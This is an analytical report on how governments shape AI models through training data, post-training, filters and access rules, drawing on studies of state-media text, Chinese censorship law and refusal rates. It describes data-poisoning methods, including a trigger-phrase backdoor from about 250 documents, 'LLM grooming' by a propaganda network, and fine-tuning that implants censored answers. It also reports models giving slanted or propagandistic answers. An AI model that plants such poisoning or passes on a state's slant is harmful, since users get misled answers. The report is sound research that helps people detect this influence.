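# How national interests can shape a deployed AI model, and how to detect it

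## What it means for a national interest to shape a model

A large language model is a computer program that learns from a very large body of text to predict the next word in a sequence. Its developer then trains it further to answer questions, write code and carry out tasks. Most people use a deployed model, which is one that the developer has made available to others, along with the instructions and filters around it. ChatGPT, from the American company OpenAI, is the best-known example. A handful of companies, most of them in the United States and China, build the leading models, and people elsewhere largely depend on those companies' decisions.

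A national interest is an aim that a government pursues for its state, such as security, economic advantage or reputation. Scholars of international relations disagree about what a state's true interest is, but this report doesn't need to settle that question, because only the aims that governments actually pursue can affect a model. A commercial interest is an aim of the company that builds or sells the model, or of its owners, advertisers or customers. A safety decision is a restriction that someone adopts to prevent harm to people, whoever the beneficiary or target is. The main difficulty of the subject is that all three often lead to the same behaviour.

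### Where a model's behaviour comes from

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, divides the making of a model into six stages, from data collection to updates after release. The stages overlap, and different developers sometimes carry out different stages.

Pretraining is the first training stage and takes by far the most computing power. Developers gather text, mostly from the internet, remove duplicates, adult sites and other unwanted material, and train the model to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across billions or trillions of examples. The run takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips and produces a base model, which is fluent and broadly informed but does not yet behave like an assistant. Filtering the text matters for influence because, as Ball and Hackemann (2026) point out in *Position*,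 a model cannot produce information missing from its pretraining text unless someone supplies it later. Some filters use crude lists of words or web domains, while more elaborate ones use a second model to pick out abstract concepts or viewpoints. Some pretraining text is also synthetic rather than written by people. *K2-Horizon* (2026), one team's account of its own open-source models, puts the synthetic part of the pretraining data at about 10 trillion tokens. When an earlier model wrote such text, the new model may pick up its habits.

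Post-training teaches the base model how to answer, what to refuse and what character to show. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model further on a much smaller set of requests paired with good replies. According to *Controllable AI* (2026), this step mostly draws out and formats abilities the model already has. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The scores may come from an automatic check, such as whether a sum is correct, or from a second model that predicts which answers human raters would prefer. Some developers replace much of the human rating with written principles. Whoever selects the example replies, briefs the raters or drafts the principles therefore influences how the model behaves.

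OpenAI's published principles, the Model Spec, illustrate how national law can enter at this stage. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a small set of hard rules that neither users nor developers who build on its models can override. These rules require models, among other things, to avoid behaviour that could violate laws. One of the company's three stated goals is to keep its "license to operate". What the rules and this goal require in practice depends on governments, although neither passage names one.

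Operators usually add further layers to a model before releasing it to the public. *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (2026), a guide for policymakers, lists specific instructions, human review and filters. The instructions form a system prompt, a standing text that the operator gives the model before the user's message, often hidden from the user. The operator can rewrite it immediately and at almost no cost. A filter is separate software that blocks or replaces a model's input or output, and it can withdraw an answer the model has already written. Neither the system prompt nor the filter changes the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

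These layers can make one model behave differently in two products. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with safeguards that passed queries on some topics to a less capable model, on average in under 5% of sessions. Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, is the same underlying model with the safeguards lifted in some areas. An outsider who compared the two products would find differences in behaviour that training did not cause.

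Release and access come last. A developer can either publish the weights for anyone to download or keep them and let customers use the model over the internet. Nobody can recall weights once they are published. An access policy sets who may use a model, which version they get and when.

Ball and Hackemann observe that states influence models mainly through the companies that build them, though with the force of law behind that influence. The table shows who can act at each stage. Its last column gives Ball and Hackemann's ratings of how much computing power a change needs and how deep it goes.

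| Stage | Who acts directly | How a government can reach it | Computing power and depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | The developer; anyone whose writing ends up in the data | Publishing or suppressing text; supplying datasets; restricting data or chips | Very high; fundamental |
| Post-training | The developer; raters; companies that adapt the model | Content laws; compulsory tests; purchase conditions | Moderate to high; persistent |
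| System prompt | The operator | Orders; purchase conditions | Negligible; superficial |
| Filter | The operator | Lists of forbidden content; orders | Up to moderate; superficial |
| Release and access | The developer; companies that resell access | Export controls; licences; bans | No rating |

Cost influences which stage of training is used to shape a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* (Albergotti, 2026) described plans for a ChatGPT tuned for the government of the United Arab Emirates (UAE). OpenAI ruled out retraining as too expensive and relied on post-training.

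### A counterfactual definition

A national interest shapes a model's behaviour if a different interest would have led to different behaviour, with the developers' other reasons unchanged. Let B(n, r) be the behaviour of a model that developers build under national interest n and other reasons r. Then n shapes the behaviour, relative to an alternative interest n′, if B(n, r) ≠ B(n′, r).

The idea comes from the philosopher David Lewis, who defined a cause as something that changes what would otherwise have happened. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) traces how Lewis and later writers refined this definition, in several ways that matter for AI models. Models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model may refuse a question once and answer it the next time. For events that involve chance, Lewis asked whether the effect would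 have been much less likely without the cause. For a model, the effect B is then a frequency, such as the refusal rate (the share of requests the model declines). Lewis also allowed causes to work through chains of events. If a ministry's wish leads to a law, the law to a briefing for raters, and the briefing to refusals, then the wish is a cause of the refusals even though no official ever saw the model.

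The alternative n′ also needs to be stated, because the effect of a cause is always relative to another cause, as the statistician Paul Holland stressed in *Statistics and Causal Inference* (1986). For example, the influence of a government that wants people to forget a massacre will probably look larger when compared with a government that wants it remembered than with one that does not care.

The simple definition fails when either of two reasons would be enough on its own. For example, a developer might refuse to write malware for safety reasons when its government would have ordered the refusal anyway. The refusal would remain if either reason were removed, so by the simple test neither made a difference. Philosophers call this overdetermination. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a fix by Christopher Hitchcock, who asks whether the effect would depend on one cause if the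 other were absent. In the malware case, this means asking whether the refusal would depend on the government's wishes if the developer had no safety concerns. If so, the national interest was sufficient for the refusal, but so was the safety policy, and crediting either alone would be misleading.

### Why nobody can observe the comparison

Nobody can observe the same unit both with and without a treatment, which Holland called the "Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference." For example, a pupil who spends the year in one arithmetic course cannot spend the same year in another. Likewise, nobody can observe how a model would have turned out if its government had wanted something else.

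Holland described two ways around the problem, and both rest on assumptions that nobody can fully test. An investigator may assume that the unit stays the same between trials, as people do when they flick a switch to see whether it controls the light. This works well for a system prompt or a filter, provided the investigator can turn it off and run the same questions on the same weights. It works less well for post-training, which changes many things at once, and worst for pretraining. A researcher can train a small model twice, with and without some body of text, to learn what effect the text has, but this doesn't show which text the developers of a large model would have gathered under a different government.

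The other way is to compare averages over many units, ideally with the treatment assigned at random. But governments are not randomly assigned to developers, and there are few leading models. Chinese and American models also differ in their makers, data and customers, so a gap between the two groups is only a correlation. Holland also required that a cause be something to which the unit could have been exposed or not, which rules out fixed attributes. A model's nationality resembles a fixed attribute, but the developer could have left out a particular order, dataset or filter, and claims about these are much easier to check.

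Secrecy makes matters worse. The public knows little about how companies build and safeguard most advanced models, partly because the companies protect trade secrets.

### Four distinctions

Influence can be a direct order or an indirect effect. On June 12, 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, as Fortune (2026) reported, whereas a company that applies the strictest country's content rules to all its users, to save the cost of regional versions, obeys that country in places where it has no authority. (The department withdrew its restriction in a letter dated June 30, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).)

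An effect can also be intended or unintended. The Commerce order applied only to foreigners, but Anthropic argued that it could comply only by disabling the two models for everyone, so Americans lost them too.

The same order helps to show the difference between changing a model's answers and changing its availability. An instruction to avoid a subject changes what users read. The order made Fable 5 unavailable to users without changing the model, so studying only its answers would not have revealed the order.

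Finally, the national interest may differ from the interest of the people in office. A person who worked on the UAE project told Albergotti that the country hopes the chatbot will project a political line consistent with the monarchy's. That is an aim of the rulers, whereas fluency in the local Arabic dialect would suit any Emirati government. The counterfactual test here is whether other people in office would want the same thing if the state's situation were unchanged. Most successors would keep a ban on revealing troop positions, but few would keep one on mocking their predecessor. The two interests are hardest to separate when rulers treat their own survival as the security of the state, which elected leaders sometimes do too.

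### Influence that the developer did not want

Under this definition, a national interest can shape a model without the developer knowing. Suppose a government removes criticism of itself from its country's websites to control what its citizens read. Text in that language then becomes biased towards the government, and a foreign company that collects the text for pretraining also collects the bias. Ball and Hackemann describe how control over public data can influence other companies' models in this way without their developers' knowledge. Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, may have a similar effect, because the new model learns to imitate the original.

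Developers also fail to teach models exactly what they intend. OpenAI acknowledges that training can accidentally produce behaviour that conflicts with its own Model Spec, and that a model can give the right outputs in training for unintended reasons. So when a company sincerely denies that a national interest shaped its model, the denial is good evidence of what the company intended but much weaker evidence about the model itself.

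### Rival explanations

A model might decline a question about its home country's army, or answer it in terms the government would like. A national interest could explain this, but so could at least five other things, and several may apply at once. Investigators try to tell these explanations apart with paired prompts, which are identical except for one feature, such as the country they name, and with records of who asked the developer for what.

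An ordinary safety policy is the most obvious alternative explanation when a model's behavior serves a national interest. A developer that wants to prevent harm will have its model refuse to help anyone attack a power grid, and that refusal also serves every government with a grid to protect. Safety policies and national interests overlap most in national security, because an attack on a state usually hurts people.

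The balance of languages in the training data can unintentionally produce a slant, a systematic tilt in a model's answers towards one government, country or company. A model whose training data covers a war mostly in English will tend to describe the war as English-speaking writers do. Language balance is an alternative explanation to national influence only if the balance arose by itself. If censors produced it, national influence reached the model through the data.

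Lower capability can look like evasion. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that current systems perform worse in languages that are rare in their training data. A vague reply about a politician in a small country may therefore come from limited training data.

Local law is harder to classify. Companies obey rules on defamation, privacy or incitement wherever they operate, and many such rules protect individuals. Others protect the government, and in those cases the national interest shapes the model through the law. Knowing that a law required an omission explains the developer's conduct but not the legislators' motives. Disclosure would at least make such omissions visible. In *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026), OpenAI promises that ChatGPT will tell users, in each response, what type of information it has left out for legal reasons and why. It also promises that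 local versions will not differ in "the substance or balance of facts presented", though their language or tone may.

Market demand can have the same effect as political pressure. In February 2026, OpenAI was piloting a version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia that follows the local curriculum, which a school might want regardless of its government's views. Customers may also prefer a chatbot that shares their view of a border dispute, and a company that provides one is pursuing a commercial interest, even if the result also suits the government. Commercial interest is a much weaker explanation when the government is the customer, because a government can impose the same requirement through a large contract as through a law.

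## State-controlled media in training data

A government that controls its country's media can influence foreign models through their pretraining data, even if it has never contacted their developers. Programs called web crawlers copy the text these media publish online, and developers anywhere can train models on it.

*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traces this route in six studies. It gives several reasons why official text reaches training data so easily. State-owned outlets depend less on sales than private newspapers, so their articles are often free to read, while the New York Times and other publishers are suing to stop AI companies from using their work without payment. Officials also repeat the same wording across many outlets, which makes it easy for a model to learn, and other websites copy it. Censorship removes criticism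 that would otherwise dilute the official version. Waight, Yang and colleagues expect the influence to be strongest when an institution publishes a lot, words its key ideas consistently, and uses a language that is rare in training data and little spoken outside the country.

### How much official text the data contain

In their first study, Waight and colleagues searched for state-coordinated media in CulturaX, a public training dataset that draws on Common Crawl, a free archive of more than 250 billion web pages. State-coordinated media is news text that a government scripts or selects, whichever outlet prints it. The researchers compared the Chinese part of CulturaX, about 189 million documents, with two collections of such text: 530,694 newspaper articles that earlier research had traced to government scripts, and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's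 political thought. They counted two documents as a match if they shared enough five-word sequences. When two research assistants checked a sample of pairs just above the threshold, one judged that 86% involved copying and the other 95%.

About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese part. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, 3.3% to 24% matched, depending on the keyword, while documents about soccer or the weather matched at about the overall rate. This difference suggests that the method did not merely pick up stock phrases that all Chinese writers use, since those should appear as often in soccer reports as in political ones. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, and most of them repeated passages rather than whole articles, so the wording had spread well beyond the outlets that first carried it.

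The researchers also report that the matches outnumber documents from Chinese Wikipedia by about 41 to 1, but this ratio counts official wording on any website and Wikipedia text only at Wikipedia's own address. When they searched for copied Wikipedia text in the same way as for official text, the ratio fell to about 12 to 1, which is the fairer comparison.

*The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider et al., 2026) identifies state media by web address instead of by wording. Its dataset, WorldStateMedia, contains 118 million articles in 114 languages, all taken from FineWeb, another public training dataset. State outlets supply only 0.2% of the Chinese-language pages. This is much lower than the earlier figure of 1.64%, probably because it leaves out copies on other sites. State media supply a far larger share in languages with little other text online, including 17.8% of pages in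 Uyghur, 8.3% in Turkmen and 7.8% in Belarusian. The count also includes public broadcasters with editorial independence, so a large share does not always mean government control. These broadcasters supply 7.7% of pages in Nynorsk, one of the two written forms of Norwegian, and 6.8% in Māori.

State media never make up more than about 0.6% of English-language pages, but the share of those state-media pages that comes from outlets under government editorial control rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% by mid-2025. Li and colleagues attribute the jump after 2024 to publishers blocking crawlers, since pages from independent outlets fell several-fold while pages from controlled outlets changed far less. They applied each outlet's 2025 classification to every year, which could distort the trend, but the share still rises from 33% to 82% with the 2022 classification.

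Developers of commercial models keep their training data secret, so public datasets show only what those developers could have used. In their second study, Waight and colleagues looked for traces of official text in the models themselves. They selected 1,000 twenty-word phrases that best distinguished state-coordinated media from other Chinese web text, gave five GPT and Claude models the first ten words of each, and checked whether the models completed the phrase almost word for word. The models did so for 3% to almost 10% of the phrases, at least as often as for common phrases from the rest of the Chinese web.

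The official phrases were, if anything, harder to complete by guessing than the ordinary ones. In CulturaX, only 6% of the official openings had a single continuation, compared with 44% of the ordinary openings. The models were therefore almost certainly trained on the official wording. We can't tell from the completion rates how much of it they were trained on, because the researchers deliberately chose phrases that recur often. Nor can we tell whether it changed the models' answers.

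### From text to answers

Training a large commercial model twice, with and without official text, would be far too expensive, so in the third study Waight and colleagues used Llama 2 13B, a model from Meta whose weights anyone can download. Llama 2 had seen very little Chinese, and so probably almost no Chinese official media. The team continued its pretraining on three different sets of Chinese documents, which produced three versions of the model:

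- news articles that the government had scripted;
- unscripted articles from the same state-controlled press, with similar topics, dates and lengths;
- ordinary web text from CulturaX, without documents that resembled the official text.

Each version then received the same brief training in answering questions, almost entirely in English. Each version answered 144 questions about China, and another model, GPT-4o, compared its answers with those of a Llama 2 that had received only the question-answering training.

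After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the answer more favourable to the Chinese government almost 80% of the time when the questions were in Chinese. One question was whether China is an autocracy. The original model and the version trained on 64,000 ordinary web documents both answered that it is. The version trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that "China is a democratic country".

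All three sets of documents made the answers more favourable, so some of the effect comes from training on Chinese text of any kind. The ordinary web text gives a rough estimate of that part. The scripted articles had a stronger effect than unscripted news on similar subjects, which suggests that scripting itself adds to the slant. The slant also spread to other languages, mainly to traditional Chinese and Japanese, which share many characters with the simplified Chinese of the articles. Repeating the experiment with a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B, led to the same conclusions.

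The experiment probably exaggerates the effect of a given amount of official text. The researchers trained the model on the official articles last, and later text tends to influence a model more than earlier text. A commercial model would be trained on the same articles among trillions of other words, followed by much longer post-training. The effect also shrank when the researchers translated the question-answering examples into Chinese. The experiment therefore shows that official text can cause a slant, but it doesn't measure the size of the effect in ChatGPT or Claude.

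### The same question in two languages

Models tend to draw more on text in the language of the question. If official media influence commercial models as they influenced Llama, questions about China should get more favourable answers in Chinese than in English. In the fourth study, GPT-3.5 answered 70 prompts about China and 191 about other countries and their leaders or institutions, each in both languages. The researchers translated the answers so that each pair was in one language, and nine research assistants chose the more favourable answer without knowing which prompt had produced it. They chose the answer to the Chinese-language prompt 75.3% of the time for China and 52.8% of the time for the other subjects. The second figure is close to chance, which suggests that GPT-3.5's answers in Chinese are not more favourable across all subjects.

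The team then repeated the test on four models with 828 new prompts and AI judges. The Chinese prompt produced the more favourable answer about China in 69% to 88% of comparisons, and the larger model from each company showed the larger gap. Several models also gave more favourable answers about Russia and North Korea in Chinese, while answers about the United States and Britain showed no clear pattern. A correction based on human ratings left these results largely unchanged, so errors by the AI judges are unlikely to explain them.

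Researchers' questions may differ from what people actually ask, so the fifth study used 822 real prompts from WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations, and 130 from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. All of them mention Xi Jinping or the Communist Party. The same pattern appeared in every model. Based on the study's sample, only about 1.7% of Chinese-language conversations in WildChat concern Chinese politics. Nearly half of these political conversations asked the model to write something, such as a school essay, so some of the slant may end up in texts that other people read.

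Chinese and English differ in much more than censorship. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* (Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt, 2025) removed some of the other differences by comparing two scripts of one language. People in mainland China mostly write simplified characters, while people in Taiwan and Hong Kong, where online censorship is less strict, mostly write traditional ones. The same sentence can appear in both scripts with identical words and grammar, but many characters are encoded differently, so a model receives different input. The study tested seven Western models on more than 1,100 censored or sensitive subjects and, as a control, 491 ordinary nouns. In one example, ChatGPT's answer about the Uyghurs in simplified characters mentioned "some tense relations" with Han people, while its answer in traditional characters accused the Chinese government of genocide.

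The overall results were less clear than this example. When prompted in Chinese, four of the seven models gave significantly less opinionated answers in simplified characters than in traditional ones. The team also trained a classifier to distinguish the censored encyclopedia of the Chinese company Baidu from Chinese Wikipedia. It labelled answers in simplified characters as censored more often for four models, but less often for the two Claude models. Only GPT-4o met the team's criteria on all four measures. Some models also treated the ordinary nouns differently in the two scripts, which censorship is unlikely to explain. The team acknowledges that cultural differences and the amount of text in each script may contribute. The results give Waight and colleagues some support but would be weak evidence alone.

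### Thirty-seven countries

The sixth study looked for the same pattern outside China. Waight and colleagues chose 37 countries whose main language has at least 70% of its speakers at home, so that one government's media policy affects most of the text in that language. They asked four GPT and Claude models almost 5,000 questions about these countries, their institutions and their leaders, in the local language and in English, and compared the results with the World Press Freedom Index. The less free a country's media, the more likely the models were to give the friendlier answer in the local language. In the countries with the freest media, using the local language made little difference or produced slightly more critical answers.

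To check whether some languages just produce more polite answers, the researchers asked about the United States and China in the same 37 languages. The relationship with press freedom mostly disappeared for those two countries. The original relationship held when they replaced the press freedom index with other measures of media freedom. The result is still a correlation, and only ten of the 37 countries fall into the two lowest categories of press freedom. Countries that control their media also differ from the rest in wealth, culture and the amount of text they put online.

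Waight and colleagues concede that none of the six studies is decisive alone, but argue that state control of the media best explains the results of all six together. That seems right for China, where they found official text in the data, its wording in the models and its effect in an experiment. For the other countries, the case rests on the correlation and the analogy with China. They also point out that a developer could hide the language gap, for example by silently translating every question into English, while leaving the official text in the data.

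Most of the models in the paper were obsolete when it appeared. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* reports that the researchers repeated their work on newer ChatGPT and Claude models, added DeepSeek and Grok, and found that the results "hold steady". When they audited GPT-5.5, then the latest ChatGPT model, they found the same relationship with media freedom across 38 countries. According to the original paper, the repeats covered the memorised phrases, the comparison of Chinese with English and the cross-national audit, so the evidence from further pretraining still comes from two older Llama models.

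### Is English a fair baseline?

A comparison between two languages cannot show which one is slanted. English-language media may also flatter their own countries and treat rivals harshly, and a test that uses English as its baseline would miss this. If English text were equally harsh on all foreign governments, the results for all 37 countries would shift by a similar amount and the correlation with press freedom would remain. It would be a greater problem if English text were especially harsh on governments that restrict the press, because text in those countries' own languages would then look favourable even if it were neutral.

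Waight and colleagues tested this by using Spanish and then Chinese as the baseline instead of English, with 30% of the original questions. The correlation remained, except for Claude Sonnet when Chinese was the baseline. A slant specific to English is therefore unlikely to explain the result, though Spanish-language media may share many of the same judgments. The Llama experiment avoids this problem because it compares each version with the original model in the same language.

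English isn't neutral either. When the researchers compared GPT-4o with DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, DeepSeek's answers were more favorable to China, Russia and North Korea, and GPT-4o's were more favorable to the United States, Britain and Germany. The comparison can't show which model is closer to the truth, and post-training may explain much of the difference.

Democratic governments also supply a large amount of training text. In WorldStateMedia, the United States is the largest source of English state media, with 15.7 million pages compared with 8.3 million for Russia. Australia and Britain come next, through public broadcasters that the dataset classes as independent. The dataset labels 58% of the American pages as government-controlled because, in 2025, the database it relies on reclassified the agency that runs Voice of America. Under the earlier classification, all the American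 pages would have counted as independent.

Private companies own most American news media, so a count of state outlets would miss any slant in their reporting. Such a slant reflects a national interest only if the reporting would have been different had the government wanted something else. A newspaper may share its government's view of a war without any pressure, and a model trained on its articles may acquire much the same slant as one trained on government-scripted news. The six studies measure the effect of media control and leave the size of any American or British slant in English text largely unknown.

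### State media in search results

Many chatbots now search the web before they answer, a technique called retrieval. Official text can then influence an answer even if the model never saw it in training. Li and colleagues tested this on 251 disputed territories, such as Crimea. They asked four models from 2024 which country each territory belongs to, using the languages of the countries that claim it. They also supplied the models with articles from those countries' state media.

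A country's articles moved the answers towards its own claims, most strongly when the articles were in English and so presumably written for foreigners. For two of the models, this more than doubled the measured bias between answers in the controlling country's language and answers in the other claimants' languages. Combining articles from all the claimants made answers more consistent across languages. But it also reduced agreement with Wikipedia, which the researchers used as their standard of accuracy, though its accuracy on such questions is open to dispute. Newer models may resist one-sided sources better.

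### Deliberate seeding

So far the influence may have been accidental, and Waight and colleagues say they have no evidence that governments deliberately tried to change models' answers. Others suspect Russia of doing so through the Pravda network, a group of websites that mostly republish Russian state media and other pro-Kremlin sources. The French government agency VIGINUM exposed the network in February 2024. According to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper about an open language model, the network had more than 190 sites and published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, apparently to reach AI training data more than human readers. Critics call this tactic "LLM grooming".

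The most widely cited evidence comes from NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation. In March 2025 it reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in about a third of their answers. The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* concluded that the network's articles had entered the chatbots' training data. But NewsGuard's statement, as quoted in Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025), refers to "retrieved data", which suggests search results. A false claim in a chatbot's answer could come from either training data or search results.

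Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found much less. Working from Britain and Switzerland, they put 13 prompts about Kremlin-linked claims to four chatbots with web search and collected 416 answers. Only 5% supported a false claim, and 8% cited a Pravda site, usually while casting doubt on the claim or presenting it as disputed. Almost all the citations followed narrow questions that reputable media had not covered. They call such gaps "data voids" and think these explain the citations better than grooming does. They also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full list of prompts, for using obscure questions designed to evade safety filters, and for counting answers that flagged a claim as disinformation among those that repeated it. Their study was small, covering one day and only English prompts.

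The two explanations are compatible. A data void explains why a chatbot finds a Pravda article, but somebody still had to publish the article, and Lawfare describes how propagandists can exploit such gaps. If the chatbot would have answered differently without the article, then the Russian government's aims shaped the answer, whether or not anyone meant to influence AI. It is unclear how often this happens, but the frequency probably depends on the subject. Riddle, summarising a study by the research group ISD, reports that questions about NATO or peace talks led chatbots to pro-Kremlin sources far more often than questions about Ukrainian refugees, and that the language of the question mattered little.

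An attacker may be able to change some of a model's behavior with a few hundred documents rather than millions. In October 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 malicious documents could make a model produce gibberish whenever a prompt contained a particular trigger phrase. Roughly the same number worked for models with 600 million and 13 billion parameters, although the larger model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text. However, nothing else in the training data showed the models how to respond to that phrase. Training data usually contains many other accounts of a war, so changing how a model describes the war probably takes far more text.

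Developers can try to filter state-controlled media out of their training data. TildeOpen's developers removed the Pravda network and other sites under EU sanctions, and also filtered Russian-language text by topic. EU sanctions are themselves government decisions, so this filter replaces some Russian influence with some European influence, even if the developers' purpose was accuracy. *SWARM* (Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) tested a blocklist on 2,183 search results in nine languages, which trained coders had labelled. The blocklist missed most of the documents that supported Russian propaganda, because mainstream sites carried such material too. Language models that read the text did better, but even the best scored only 0.73 on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, where 1 is perfect. Smaller models often mistook an article about a propaganda claim for one that endorsed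 it.

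## Censorship law, post-training and filters in Chinese models

The Chinese government also influences Chinese models directly, through rules on what they may say. The main rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect on August 15, 2023 and apply to services offered to the public in China. Article 4 requires providers to uphold "core socialist values" and bans content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, endangers national security, harms the nation's image, or undermines national unity and social stability. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) describes the Measures as an extension of China's older internet censorship, in which companies police their own platforms and the government may fine or close those that fail to do so.

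### What a developer must do before launch

The Measures make developers responsible for using lawful training data, screening out banned content and retraining models that produce it. Services that could sway public opinion or mobilise people must also undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, before they launch. The April 2023 draft would have required every service offered to the public to undergo the assessment, according to the Library of Congress (2023). *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), a study by the Slovak think tank CEIAS, reports that 611 services and 306 apps had registered by November 2025.

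A technical standard turns these duties into numbers. The first version appeared in February 2024, and its successor, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025. Its main requirements are:

- reviewers check 4,000 items of training data by hand, and software scans a 10% sample, of which more than 98% must comply;
- the developer prepares 2,000 test questions covering the listed risks, and the model must handle at least 90% acceptably, either by refusing or by staying within approved limits;
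- the model must refuse at least 95% of a set of 300 questions that it ought to refuse, but no more than 5% of harmless ones;
- the developer keeps a list of at least 10,000 sensitive keywords.

The figures for data checks and compulsory refusals come from a summary by Tech Jack Solutions, a vendor, and the others come from CEIAS. The standard is formally only a recommendation, but a company must pass the assessment to launch a public service. *National Standard of the People's Republic of China*, a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says in its introduction that it is unclear how enforceable the stricter rules are while Chinese companies compete so fiercely and release models so quickly. CEIAS also thinks developers probably write the harmless questions used to test for wrongful refusals themselves, so a model could pass and still refuse innocent questions close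 to a banned subject.

The standard mixes ordinary safety decisions with protection of the state. The 2024 version names more than 30 risks, according to CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. Some, such as leaks of personal data, concern regulators everywhere, while others cover answers about China's political system and history. *Guided Intelligence*, a China Media Project report by Colville, Yang and colleagues, funded by the Swedish Psychological Defence Agency, examines sample test questions that apparently come from the standards committee. One question, listed under separatism, is how to use social media to promote democratisation in Taiwan. The only one about biological weapons is how to accuse a country, without evidence, of developing them. Restrictions on such questions protect the government's claims and reputation much more than anyone's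 physical safety. The ban on inciting people to overthrow the socialist system also protects the Communist Party's hold on power, which is an interest of the people in office.

### Data selection and post-training

Developers can comply by changing the training data, the post-training or the filters around the model. The CAC described some of these changes in an account of a 2025 enforcement campaign, which Pan and Xu quote. It said that the company Baichuan had stopped using questionable data sources and adopted strict rules for web crawling, and that other companies had improved the software that blocks sensitive political and pornographic content. The CAC has reason to exaggerate its success, but its account is still rare direct evidence that official demands changed how companies build their products.

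Removing text from the training data is not enough, because nobody can check trillions of words and a model can produce banned statements that it never read. Post-training is more precise and can require very few examples. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) trained a small Qwen model from Alibaba on 1,000 reasoning examples plus censored answers about Taiwan. With only 30 such answers, the model gave censored responses to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan, and its scores in mathematics and science barely fell. Ten examples of a fixed refusal worked even better. The model also began to censor Chinese political subjects that the added examples did not cover.

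This experiment shows only what a developer could do, but a comparison of DeepSeek's own models also points to post-training. Colville and colleagues found almost no official messaging in DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an experimental model, and some of the highest levels in R1-0528, an update of the company's main reasoning model. Both started from the same pretrained model, so the pretraining data alone cannot explain the difference.

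### Refusals, omissions and official positions

Pan and Xu measured the results with 145 questions about Chinese politics. They drew the subjects from events censored on social media, reports by Human Rights Watch, and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked. They posed the questions to four Chinese models (Baichuan, ChatGLM, Ernie Bot and DeepSeek) and five American ones, in most cases 100 times each.

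When asked in Chinese, Baichuan refused to answer 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No American model refused more than 2.8% of the time. The Chinese models also gave shorter answers on average, even excluding refusals. Error rates were more mixed. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the GPT models, but Baichuan and ChatGLM were within that range, at about 8%.

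Some of the errors were omissions. When asked about internet censorship, one Chinese model answered that the government manages the internet in accordance with the law, but left out the Great Firewall, which blocks foreign websites. Other errors were inventions, such as one model's description of Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize winner whom China imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist. Censorship may have caused this error, but models also often invent things about people they have little information about.

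To check whether Chinese models were simply weaker or more cautious than American ones, Pan and Xu looked separately at 30 less sensitive questions, on subjects that the Chinese search engine Baidu covers. The gap in refusals was much smaller on these, so general caution, scarce computing power or different customers can't fully explain the gap on more sensitive questions. The less sensitive questions are not as useful for ruling out training data as a cause, because subjects that Baidu covers are probably also more common in Chinese text. Comparing languages helps with this. The models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but this difference was much smaller than the one between Chinese and American models.

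Pan and Xu warn that their study is observational and does not show that regulation caused the refusals. The timing is consistent with regulation being the cause, since ChatGLM, the only Chinese model in the study from before the Measures took effect, refused least. But ChatGLM also has academic origins, which could explain why it refused less. The exact rates are out of date because three of the four Chinese models date from 2023 and DeepSeek from 2025.

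Refusals are also only the most visible form of censorship. Naseh and colleagues collected 10,030 prompts that DeepSeek-R1 censored but none of three American models flagged as unsafe. R1 refused only 2.7% of these prompts and answered the rest with stock statements favourable to China, for example that Taiwan has been part of China since ancient times. Counting only refusals would therefore miss nearly all of this censorship. The researchers chose the prompts because R1 censored them, so the collection can't show how common the behaviour is. But they also wrote 30 new questions on each of 96 sensitive subjects, and R1 censored all 30 questions on 66 of the subjects.

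The comparison with American models matters because a prompt about China can also be dangerous. When Naseh and colleagues tested OpenAI's o3-mini-high on an older public collection of 1,156 prompts about the Communist Party, it declined about 83% of them. Many of the prompts asked for something harmful, so the model may have refused them for ordinary safety reasons.

Promotion can also be subtler than a slogan. Colville and colleagues call stock answers "hard propaganda" and use "soft propaganda" for answers that look normal but select or arrange facts to favour the government. When they asked Qwen2.5 about China's international reputation, it mostly listed achievements and put the criticism under a single heading, followed by China's reply. Soft propaganda is harder to count because an honest answer might also include some praise.

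### Newer models

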